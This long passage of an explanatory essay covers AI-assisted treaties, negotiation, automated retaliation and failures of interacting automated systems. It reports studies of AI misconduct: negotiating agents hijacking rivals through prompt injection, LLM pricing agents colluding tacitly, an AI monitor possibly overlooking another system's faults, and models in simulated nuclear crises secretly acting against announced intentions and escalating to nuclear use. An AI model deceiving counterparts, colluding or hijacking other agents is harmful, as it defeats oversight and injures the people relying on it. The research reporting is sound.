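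Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations does not exist yet. Nor does anyone know how to ensure that a delegate pursues its user's real interests rather than telling the user something pleasing. Forethought also acknowledges a mathematical limit on how well any mediator can do when the parties have reason to lie.

The best-known version is a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983. Suppose the lowest price a seller would take is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and so is the highest price a buyer would pay. A deal would benefit both of them half the time. But the seller gains by overstating their lowest price, and the buyer gains by understating their highest. If the parties take part voluntarily and nobody subsidises them, the best possible mediator closes a deal only when the buyer's highest price exceeds the seller's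 lowest by at least 25. That happens 28 per cent of the time, so 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals are lost, though these are the smaller ones and account for only 16 per cent of the possible gains. The limit applies to human and automated mediators alike, however fast they work, and a mediator can exceed it only by checking what the parties claim.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in 2025 in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents generally did better, much as warm human negotiators do. But some agents also used *prompt injection*, a tactic with no close human equivalent, in which one agent writes text to hijack the other's instructions. A government would be unlikely to let an AI agent negotiate in arms talks if an opponent might take control of it this way.

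#### The Habermas Machine

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a system called the Habermas Machine and described it in *Science* in 2024. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the research. In small groups, they privately wrote down their opinions on public policy questions. A language model drafted several statements that might represent the whole group, a second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

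In one comparison, a participant acted as mediator and wrote a statement from the same opinions the machine used. People preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process, and the system also worked with a group the researchers had chosen to resemble the British population.

These are modest gains. The human mediators were amateurs, and the machine still lost 44 per cent of the comparisons. The setting was also easy for both, because participants had little to gain by hiding their views and the final statement committed them to nothing. The experiment therefore supports the idea that machines can help people find wording they agree on, which Forethought treats as a separate tool called fast facilitation. It is much weaker evidence about negotiators who bluff, or who sign and then cheat.

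### Automated arbitration and confidential monitoring

Forethought's arbitration tool would handle disputes over existing agreements. When the parties sign, an AI system states its interpretation of the main terms, which they confirm or correct. If a dispute arises later, the system collects records and messages, interviews both sides, and simulates a debate between reasonable points of view. It then gives a judgment with its reasons. The parties can agree beforehand that it will also release money from escrow or impose a penalty. The losing party can pay a small fee for a fuller automated review or a larger fee to involve human auditors, and can go to court as a last resort.

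Language models can already do basic versions of most of these steps, according to Forethought, but their judgment may not be good enough when the stakes are high. They are poor at weighing conflicting evidence about events in the physical world, and nobody can yet verify that they are neutral. States face a further difficulty because there is no higher court to hear a final appeal.

Automatic payment also means that mistaken payments go through. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network, and drained about 3.6 million units of the network's currency. The program had followed its rules. Most of the network's users then agreed to rewrite the shared record and return the money. This was probably the only way to repair the damage, but it also showed that an "automatic" commitment lasted only as long as enough people chose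 to honour it. A treaty that runs on software has the same trade-off, since any override that can correct a wrong penalty can also cancel a deserved one.

The third tool, confidential monitoring, addresses private information most directly. Organisation A wants to show organisation B that it is keeping an agreement, but does not want to open its files. They jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. The auditor reads all of A's data and asks for anything that appears to be missing. It then reports its answers to both organisations, along with how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. After they receive the report, the auditor's servers delete the data.

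Forethought considers this technically difficult, since the most useful versions may need extremely high reliability. A needs to be sure that nothing leaks, and B that the files are genuine. If A is dishonest, it might show the auditor a complete but invented company, so Forethought suggests that developers start with systems that try to detect whether their surroundings are real. The more ambitious versions would also need hardware that both sides trust.

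Assadi gives an example of how hard this is. The Underhanded C Contest invites programmers to write code that looks innocent to expert readers but does something malicious. In 2015 the organisers and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, based the contest on an imaginary disarmament treaty. Inspectors would measure an object, and a program would output only "yes" or "no" to whether it was a nuclear warhead, to keep its design secret. The winning entry changed the number of bytes that the program analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead and a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

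#### Collusion and coups

Coordination failures sometimes protect the public. Companies that want to fix prices have trouble trusting one another, because each could win customers by secretly charging less. People plotting a coup have even more trouble, since any of them might be an informer. A confidential auditor could assure every member of either group that the others were keeping their word, without outsiders learning of it.

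Forethought warns of both dangers, including collusion between AI companies against everyone else. It also worries that people may become more selfish if automatic systems replace forms of cooperation that reward decency. It still thinks the benefits of some versions of the technology probably outweigh the risks. It argues that other people will build these tools anyway, and that some uses, such as facilitation that everyone can observe, offer little to a conspirator. But Forethought calls the balance an open question, and the difficulty is greatest for the tools that states need most, because arms control and conspiracies both depend on confidentiality.

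### AI systems that follow treaties

Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed in *Treaty-Following AI* (2025) that states could build treaties into the AI agents that work for them. Such an agent would generally obey its own government but refuse to do anything that broke a particular treaty. If a state had promised not to attack power grids, for instance, its agents would refuse to plan such an attack even if ordered to. A government might find it hard to cheat on a large scale if most of its skilled workers were such agents.

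Each state would run its own agents, so the scheme needs no central controller, and an agent that mistakenly refused an order would usually do less damage than one that mistakenly imposed a punishment. But a government could give the forbidden work to people, or to a second set of agents without the restriction. Other states would need to know which agents it was using for what, so the problem of monitoring would remain. The agents would also have to interpret phrases that diplomats had deliberately left vague.

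Assadi discusses a stronger idea from Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which former rivals jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement by themselves. These would add a penalty for cheating, but the rivals would have to cooperate on an engineering project that either side might sabotage. If the robots ended up with the wrong goals, they would also threaten the parties that had armed them.

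### Programs that read each other's code

Game theory describes precisely what automatic commitment can do. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In *chicken*, two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. The payoffs below are again only illustrative, with A's listed first and B's second.

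| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate, or both swerve | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A alone defects, or drives straight | 5, 0 | 5, 1 |
| Both defect, or both drive straight | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

People who play the prisoner's dilemma only once have no later round in which to reward or punish each other, so the standard theory predicts that both will defect. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how this changes if each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. Both could submit this one:

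*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so the programs cooperate and each player gets 3 points. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 point. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable without courts, reputations or future interactions.

But a single extra space would break the match. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program. One version cooperates outright 10 per cent of the time. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one simulated program cooperates outright, which takes ten rounds on average. Every program in the chain then copies that cooperation. A program that always defects would average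 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 points against this one, compared with the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs like these can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including very unequal ones, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. The two players might also be companies fixing prices at their customers' expense, so the result does not rule out the collusion that worries Forethought.

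It also assumes that each side can read the program the other will actually run. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by sharing their code. Assadi is not convinced, because if those systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no more transparent to them than people's brains are to people.

#### Two drivers who cannot swerve

The matching program also works in chicken, with "swerve" in place of "cooperate" and "drive straight" in place of "defect". Both drivers swerve and get 3 points each, and a driver who switches to another program gets no more than 1. If a stray space keeps the programs from matching, the players in the prisoner's dilemma fall back to 1 point each, but in chicken both programs drive straight and the drivers crash.

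Chicken also rewards the side that commits first. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, imagined a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. The other driver then has to swerve, because swerving earns 1 point and crashing earns 0. A program that always drives straight has the same effect on any opponent that reads its code and responds sensibly. The opponent gets 1 point and the program gets 5, so each side has a reason to commit early and ignore what the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, called this the *commitment races* problem in 2019. If both sides commit before either learns of the other's commitment, they crash, because each was relying on the other to swerve.

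To estimate roughly how often this might happen, suppose that drivers who have not bound themselves always swerve, and that each side decides whether to bind itself without seeing the other's choice. Let *p* be the chance that the other side binds itself. Binding oneself then scores 5(1 − *p*) on average, and staying free scores *p* + 3(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is two thirds. If both sides bind themselves with that probability, they crash 44 per cent of the time. If a crash scores −100 instead of 0, *p* falls to about 2 per cent and they crash only about once in 2,650 games.

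The prospect of a worse disaster makes a calculating player more careful, which gives some support to deterrence. But this result depends on both players knowing the stakes and on devices never going off by mistake.

### The doomsday machine and Perimeter

Kahn described an extreme case of automatic commitment in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). A computer connected to sensors across the United States would control a device deep underground that could destroy all human life. If the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, it would set the device off. Such a machine would be useful as a deterrent because it would be frightening, cheap and nearly impossible to stop by persuasion. Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it, and a single failure of deterrence, through a mistake or a reckless enemy, would kill everyone.

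The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why giving up control can be an advantage. A threat to retaliate may be hard to believe if carrying it out would only bring the threatener more destruction. It is more convincing if the threatener has no way to back down and the other side knows it.

The nearest real system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. Its outline is fairly well documented. *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, draws on the testimony of Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on the system, and reports that it went on duty in January 1985. In a war, it would launch command rockets to fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. In 2011, Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's strategic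 missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty.

Reports differ about how automatic Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear launch system, is. According to Yarynich, the leadership had to switch it on in a crisis. It then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the military command. If it found both, a few officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to decide whether to launch the rockets. Hoffman says that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but did not build it. But some other former officials told American interviewers in the 1990s about a system that could fire without any human decision. Outsiders cannot check either account or tell how Russia has changed the system since.

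#### Does automatic retaliation make leaders more patient?

Supporters argue that such systems reduce the pressure to launch early. A leader who sees signs of an attack may fear that waiting means losing the ability to respond. Suppose the leader counts that as a loss of 50 points, and launching by mistake as a loss of 100. If *q* is the chance that the attack is real, launching looks better when 50*q* is more than 100(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 67 per cent. If Perimeter guarantees a response and cuts the loss from waiting to 5, the leader should launch only when *q* is above 95 per cent.

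The journalist Nicholas Thompson reported in *Wired* in 2009 that people familiar with Perimeter said one of its purposes was to calm Soviet commanders who might otherwise have acted on a false alarm. The system's secrecy is consistent with this, because a device that American leaders had never heard of could not deter them but could still reassure Soviet leaders. Perimeter also required explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a signal on a screen, so a false warning like NORAD's in 1979 would not have met its conditions.

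This is a reasonable argument for being able to retaliate after an attack, but submarines also provide that ability. Britain's prime ministers write letters to the commanders of its missile submarines about what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters also commit the country in advance, but they leave the last step to a person who can look for other evidence. A machine adds the most for a state that doubts whether its forces, or the people in charge of them, would survive. It also adds a risk of error, since it might classify an accidental explosion combined with a communications failure as an attack.

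In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who taught at US Air Force institutions, argued that the United States might need a similar automated system because faster weapons were leaving presidents too little time to decide. If it built one, each country's sensors would be set to detect the effects of the other's weapons.

### Pledges to keep people in control

Several nuclear powers have promised not to let machines decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control over every action critical to such a decision. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision itself. Russia did not join either statement.

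The latest promise covers more than nuclear weapons. After a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi had proposed working together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

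Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The two governments also have not said which operations count as major. A promise like this is unusually hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state could remove a person from a chain of command by changing its software an hour after the inspectors left. The person might also remain and approve whatever the machine recommended.

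### What states will accept

With all of these tools, governments must accept the terms before machines can check or enforce them. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, but they used different names for the talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

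Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that their interests would not always coincide. Days before the leaders met, Washington tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. The summit produced a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

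In Fearon's terms, the incident channel could ease the problem of private information. If an AI agent attacked an American network, officials could ask Beijing whether it was responsible, although they would still have to decide whether to believe the answer. The channel does not ease the commitment problem, because neither side has accepted inspections or a penalty for breaking its word. Like a telephone hotline, it is also not a form of automated coordination.

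Both governments may prefer it that way. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations. He might favour national rules and reject international ones, but a machine-enforced treaty would be international. On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on nuclear risks but set no date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

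Better verification can change which agreements states will accept. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections to detect underground nuclear tests, so their 1963 treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could monitor the other with its own instruments. Seismology has since improved, and the organisation set up to verify the comprehensive test ban has built a worldwide network of about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, but North Korea has still not ratified the comprehensive ban.

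## How interacting automated systems fail together

The stations that monitor the test ban send their readings to people, who can debate them for days. Many other automated systems respond directly to one another, and a group of them can fail even when each one works as its maker intended. Premise 4 of the necessity argument requires that automation add less risk than it removes, which depends partly on how often these group failures happen and how severe they are. Most of the evidence about systems with no central controller comes from markets and AI agents, but the theory of such failures began with nuclear power stations.

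### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are tightly coupled and have *complex interactions*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

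His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979. The cooling-water pumps stopped, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure but then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room went out. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument indicated that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was ordinary, but nobody had prepared for the combination.

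Engineers cannot find such combinations by testing each part alone. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. How far a failure spreads depends on the coupling. If each failure causes *R* further failures on average, and *R* is below 1, a single fault leads to a total of

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

failures. That is 2 when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *R* is above 1, the failures can spread through the whole system. Owners who keep adding connections may therefore see only small failures for years, and take them as evidence of safety, until *R* gets close to 1.

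Perrow thought there was no good way to run the most dangerous systems. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because there is no time to improvise and everyone must follow the plan immediately. Systems with complex interactions need decentralised control, because only the people closest to a strange fault can work out what it is. Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide both kinds of control to a system that needed them. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

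Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to do complex, tightly coupled work safely, which the literature calls *high-reliability organisations*. Air traffic controllers and the crews of American aircraft carriers had few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this to leaders who put safety first, plenty of backups, constant training and a willingness to learn from small mistakes. Authority could also shift to people of lower rank. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on deck can stop a landing.

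Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's view, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. Sagan still found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for a saboteur, shot at it and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

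Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. He also argued that backups can cause accidents by adding connections, hiding faults and making people bolder. Still, none of the near misses led to a nuclear explosion or a war. Sagan suspects luck, but a supporter of the Berkeley researchers could credit good practice, and we cannot tell from the record which is right. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute because it gives no accident rate, so a long safe period never counts against it. The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records.

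The high-reliability argument also applies less well to automated systems without central control, because it describes organisations whose leaders can put safety first and whose staff can stop the work. Hundreds of trading programs with different owners have no common leader or shared training. If high reliability is achievable, it may be easier to achieve under a single management, which would be an advantage of central control.

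### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash, automated traders failed together although nobody controlled all of them. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and share trading. It focuses on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. Investors were already worried about European government debt that day. By early afternoon, standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from about $6 billion to $2.65 billion, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the findings in the trade publication FOW.

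A mutual fund then used a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. It took about twenty minutes, while a sale of similar size that the fund had made partly by hand within the past year had taken five hours.

| Time in New York | What happened |
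|---|---|
| 2.32 p.m. | The fund's program starts to sell |
| 2.41 to 2.44 | High-frequency traders, which had built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini falls about 3 per cent |
| 2.45:13 to 2.45:27 | These traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2.45:28 | With less than 1 per cent of the morning's offers to buy remaining, the exchange's computer stops trading |
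| 2.45:33 | Trading resumes after five seconds and the price steadies |
| 2.51 | The fund's program finishes, having sold into a rising market |
| 3.08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the fall |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little at any time. In the 14 seconds before the halt, these programs passed the same contracts back and forth, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. The fund's program measured only volume, so it counted this trading the same as real demand. Under its rule, another 27,000 contracts of trading would allow it to sell about 2,400 more, even though the fast traders had bought a net total of only 200.

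A simple model shows how this can become a loop. Suppose that every contract the program sells leads to *m* further trades between other firms within the next minute. Those trades and the original sale raise the program's next round of sales by 0.09(1 + *m*) contracts. Above about ten further trades, this is more than 1, and the sales feed on themselves. (The real market was messier, and the price collapsed within minutes, so the model shows only that the rule could produce a runaway.)

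*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every account's E-mini trades on that day and the three days before. The 16 fastest trading accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and all the short-term middlemen together never held more than 6,000, a small fraction of what the fund wanted to sell. The fast traders' buying and selling had the same relation to the price during the crash as before it. Their programs followed their usual pattern, without malfunctioning, in a market with far more selling than they could absorb, as one would expect from Perrow's theory.

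Other traders spread the fall to the share market by buying cheap E-minis while selling shares, or funds that hold shares. This is normally useful because it keeps the prices in line. Many firms' programs then shut down, since such sudden moves might have meant bad data. Each shutdown was prudent for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers. Between 2.40 and 3.00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at least 60 per cent away from the shares' and funds' earlier prices, some at a penny and some at $100,000.

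#### Why five seconds were enough

The automatic halt worked well, stopping a crash in automated trading. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the E-mini rose more than 40 points, or nearly 4 per cent, in the three minutes after trading resumed. The halt lasted only five seconds, too short for most people to make a decision, but new orders could arrive while no trades took place, and the exchange then found a single price to restart from.

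It could do so because every E-mini trades on one exchange, which had the authority to halt them all. Shares trade in many places, and nothing halted trading across all of them that afternoon. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Ananth Madhavan (2012), which found that the funds with the most absurd prices tended to trade across more venues. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a trading halt needs to cover every venue where a falling asset trades. This supports central control within a market, but not necessarily a single controller for all markets. Regulators later introduced halts for individual shares.

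#### The dispute over the cause

The fund, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, denied causing the crash. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports the fund's statement that its sale made up only 1 per cent of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day, and that the price rose during part of the sale. But volume is a poor measure of the sale's effect, just as it was a poor guide for the program. Much of the 5.7 million came from contracts changing hands repeatedly, whereas the fund's 75,000 contracts were a net sale.

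CME Group (2010) told the US Senate that its markets had functioned properly. Researchers have since disputed other parts of the official account. According to a review by Kirilenko and colleagues, one study found signs of trouble in the orders hours earlier, and another found that half of the fund's orders set a minimum price, which casts some doubt on the claim that its program ignored prices. In 2015, American prosecutors brought 22 criminal charges against Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, according to Encyclopedia.pub. They accused him, among other things, of using programs to move the price by placing large orders he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains unclear.

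The regulators' narrative relied partly on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. Chilton (2010), one of the regulators' commissioners, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was no one culprit. If he was right, removing any single participant might not have made the market safe.

The Flash Crash did tiny damage compared with a global catastrophe. Most prices recovered within half an hour, and the exchanges cancelled the trades whose prices were furthest from normal, although investors who had sold at a loss of, say, 40 per cent got nothing back. To approach Bostrom's threshold, a crash would have to halve world output for a decade. It would need to destroy banks and stop payments for long enough to close factories and farms, and governments would have to be unable to reverse it. The Flash Crash is therefore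 much better evidence about how harm starts than about how large it can get. A similar loop between machines that control weapons or chemical plants would be more dangerous, even if it were no faster, because any explosion it caused could not be undone.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Traders in the Flash Crash would have been better off if their programs had coordinated, but in other settings programs may coordinate too well. The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two simulated firms sold similar products that each cost 1 unit to make. In theory, the firms would charge about 1.47 if they competed and about 1.92 if they acted as a single monopoly.

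Each firm used *Q-learning*, a method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and updates it after every round. The programs started with no information about the market. They had access to past prices but could not send messages, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. In the main experiment, they eventually earned about 85 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would have made.

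The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other. The second program cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices climbed back to their earlier level. Human cartels punish cheats in a similar way, and this response is why the high prices lasted. The effect weakened with more firms, as the programs earned 64 per cent of the extra profit with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

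But the programs learned very slowly, taking an average of about 850,000 rounds, or over 2,300 years at one price change a day. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then compete against rivals it had not trained with. Language models need far fewer rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave GPT-4 a similar task, with instructions to seek long-run profit and no mention of collusion. Pairs of agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions raised or lowered the prices, so a firm could cause collusion without meaning to.

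Some evidence comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Stations that appeared to have adopted it earned higher margins only if they had competitors nearby. Where there were just two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted it. Weaker competition explains this better than more efficient pricing does, since more efficient pricing should have helped isolated stations too. But the researchers had to infer from price changes which stations used the software, and they could not see how it worked.

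For the sellers, this is successful coordination, because price competition has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma and their programs avoid undercutting each other. Customers, who had no part in the arrangement, pay higher prices. Whether an outcome counts as a coordination failure therefore depends on whose interests one includes. Such pricing is also hard to prosecute, because competition law generally forbids agreements between firms, and here there may be no agreement.

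Higher petrol prices are among the least catastrophic harms in this field. The harm would be closer to a global catastrophe if programs withheld essentials such as food or medicine across the whole world at once and governments failed to step in. A more plausible danger is tacit cooperation over something other than price. For example, if an AI monitor overlooked another system's faults because doing so was easier, a dangerous system could look safe.

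### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into three kinds. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate between agents that want the same thing, as when two cars swerve to the same side to avoid each other. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate between agents that want different things. *Collusion* is cooperation that should not happen, and the German petrol stations are one of the paper's examples.

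The Flash Crash is hard to place among the three kinds of failure. The traders wanted different things, as buyers and sellers do, but hardly any of them wanted the market to collapse. Hammond and colleagues also list causes that can appear in all three kinds, including network effects and destabilising dynamics, and these describe the crash better.

Distinguishing between miscoordination, conflict and collusion is most useful for choosing a remedy. Two cars that can exchange messages will stop swerving into each other, but a message channel between two pricing programs would make collusion easier. A designer who opens channels between AI agents to prevent miscoordination may therefore cause collusion. Preventing conflict takes more than messages, such as the enforceable commitments that states often lack.

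### AI agents that share a fishery

Free riding is a form of conflict. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI agents can avoid it without anyone in charge. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, five copies of a language model fished in a simulated lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decided how much to catch and then discussed the results. The remaining fish doubled in number, up to the lake's limit.

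If the five agents take 50 tonnes a month between them, the remaining 50 double and refill the lake, so each agent can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, the stock falls to 40 tonnes and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tonnes but only 40 are left, so the fishery collapses. The same happens if one agent takes 20 tonnes a month while the others take 10.

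Of 15 models, all but the strongest failed to sustain the lake and two similar resources, and even the best kept a resource going for the full twelve months in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents overfished more when they could not talk to one another. Agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did.

More capable models may not solve free-rider problems easily. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 study by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish or reward one another. Several models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less than some ordinary models did, perhaps because working through the problem also shows that an agent gains by free riding.

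Both studies used models that are well out of date, so we can learn little about current systems from their failure rates. The agents also had no owners to intervene, whereas a real fishing company could change its agent's instructions after a bad month, and a government could set a quota. For such a failure to become a global catastrophe, agents would need to control something like the world's water or farmland and ruin it before people noticed the decline. Most natural resources decline over years, so people would usually have time to notice. The exceptions are likely to be resources that machines can use up quickly, such as network capacity, which the Slammer worm exhausted in three minutes.

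### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

A war between nuclear powers could cross Bostrom's threshold even if no second system contributed. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how AI models behave as the leaders of two such powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

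On every turn, each player assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both players moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

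At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation but an accident raised it to all-out war. (A few of the paper's footnotes describe these two cases as deliberate choices, but its main text explicitly says they were not.) No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

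A model's behaviour depended heavily on which model it faced. The same scenario, a test of an alliance, went very differently for three pairs of models.

| Pair | Highest level reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Nuclear alerts and posturing | 40 turns |

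Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only against itself in this scenario might have called it safe. Deadlines also changed its behaviour. Without a time limit, it was restrained and lost every game against the other models, but with a deadline it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, makes a related criticism of AI companies' safety policies, which tended to assess one model at a time even though several models that are each below a danger threshold might exceed it together.

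The experiment also shows how accidents can contribute to escalation. A player that saw an unexpectedly harsh move could not tell whether it was deliberate. Some models then exploited their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless. In Perrow's terms, this is a complex interaction between two systems that share no parts.

But 21 games are very few, and the rules may explain much of the high rate of nuclear use. Every game ended with a winner, the strikes harmed no real people, and some scenarios told the player that its opportunity might not come again. Payne points out that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so the effects of deadline and scenario are hard to separate. No group of people played the same games, so there is no human rate to compare with the 95 per cent. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with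 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarises it as finding the models significantly more aggressive. Neither Claude Sonnet 4 nor Gemini 3 Flash was its maker's strongest model even when Payne published his results.

To cause a catastrophe, interacting automated systems would need both effective control over a decision and the means to do enough damage. The programs in the Flash Crash had full authority to act but could not do much lasting damage. A nuclear arsenal could do enough damage, but no government is known to have given a language model authority over one, and Payne says that nobody proposes to. For models to gain effective control, two governments would have to hand over the decision or keep a person in the chain who approved whatever the model advised. The second is easier to imagine, especially if leaders on both sides had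 only minutes to decide and each knew that the other was using a similar adviser.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

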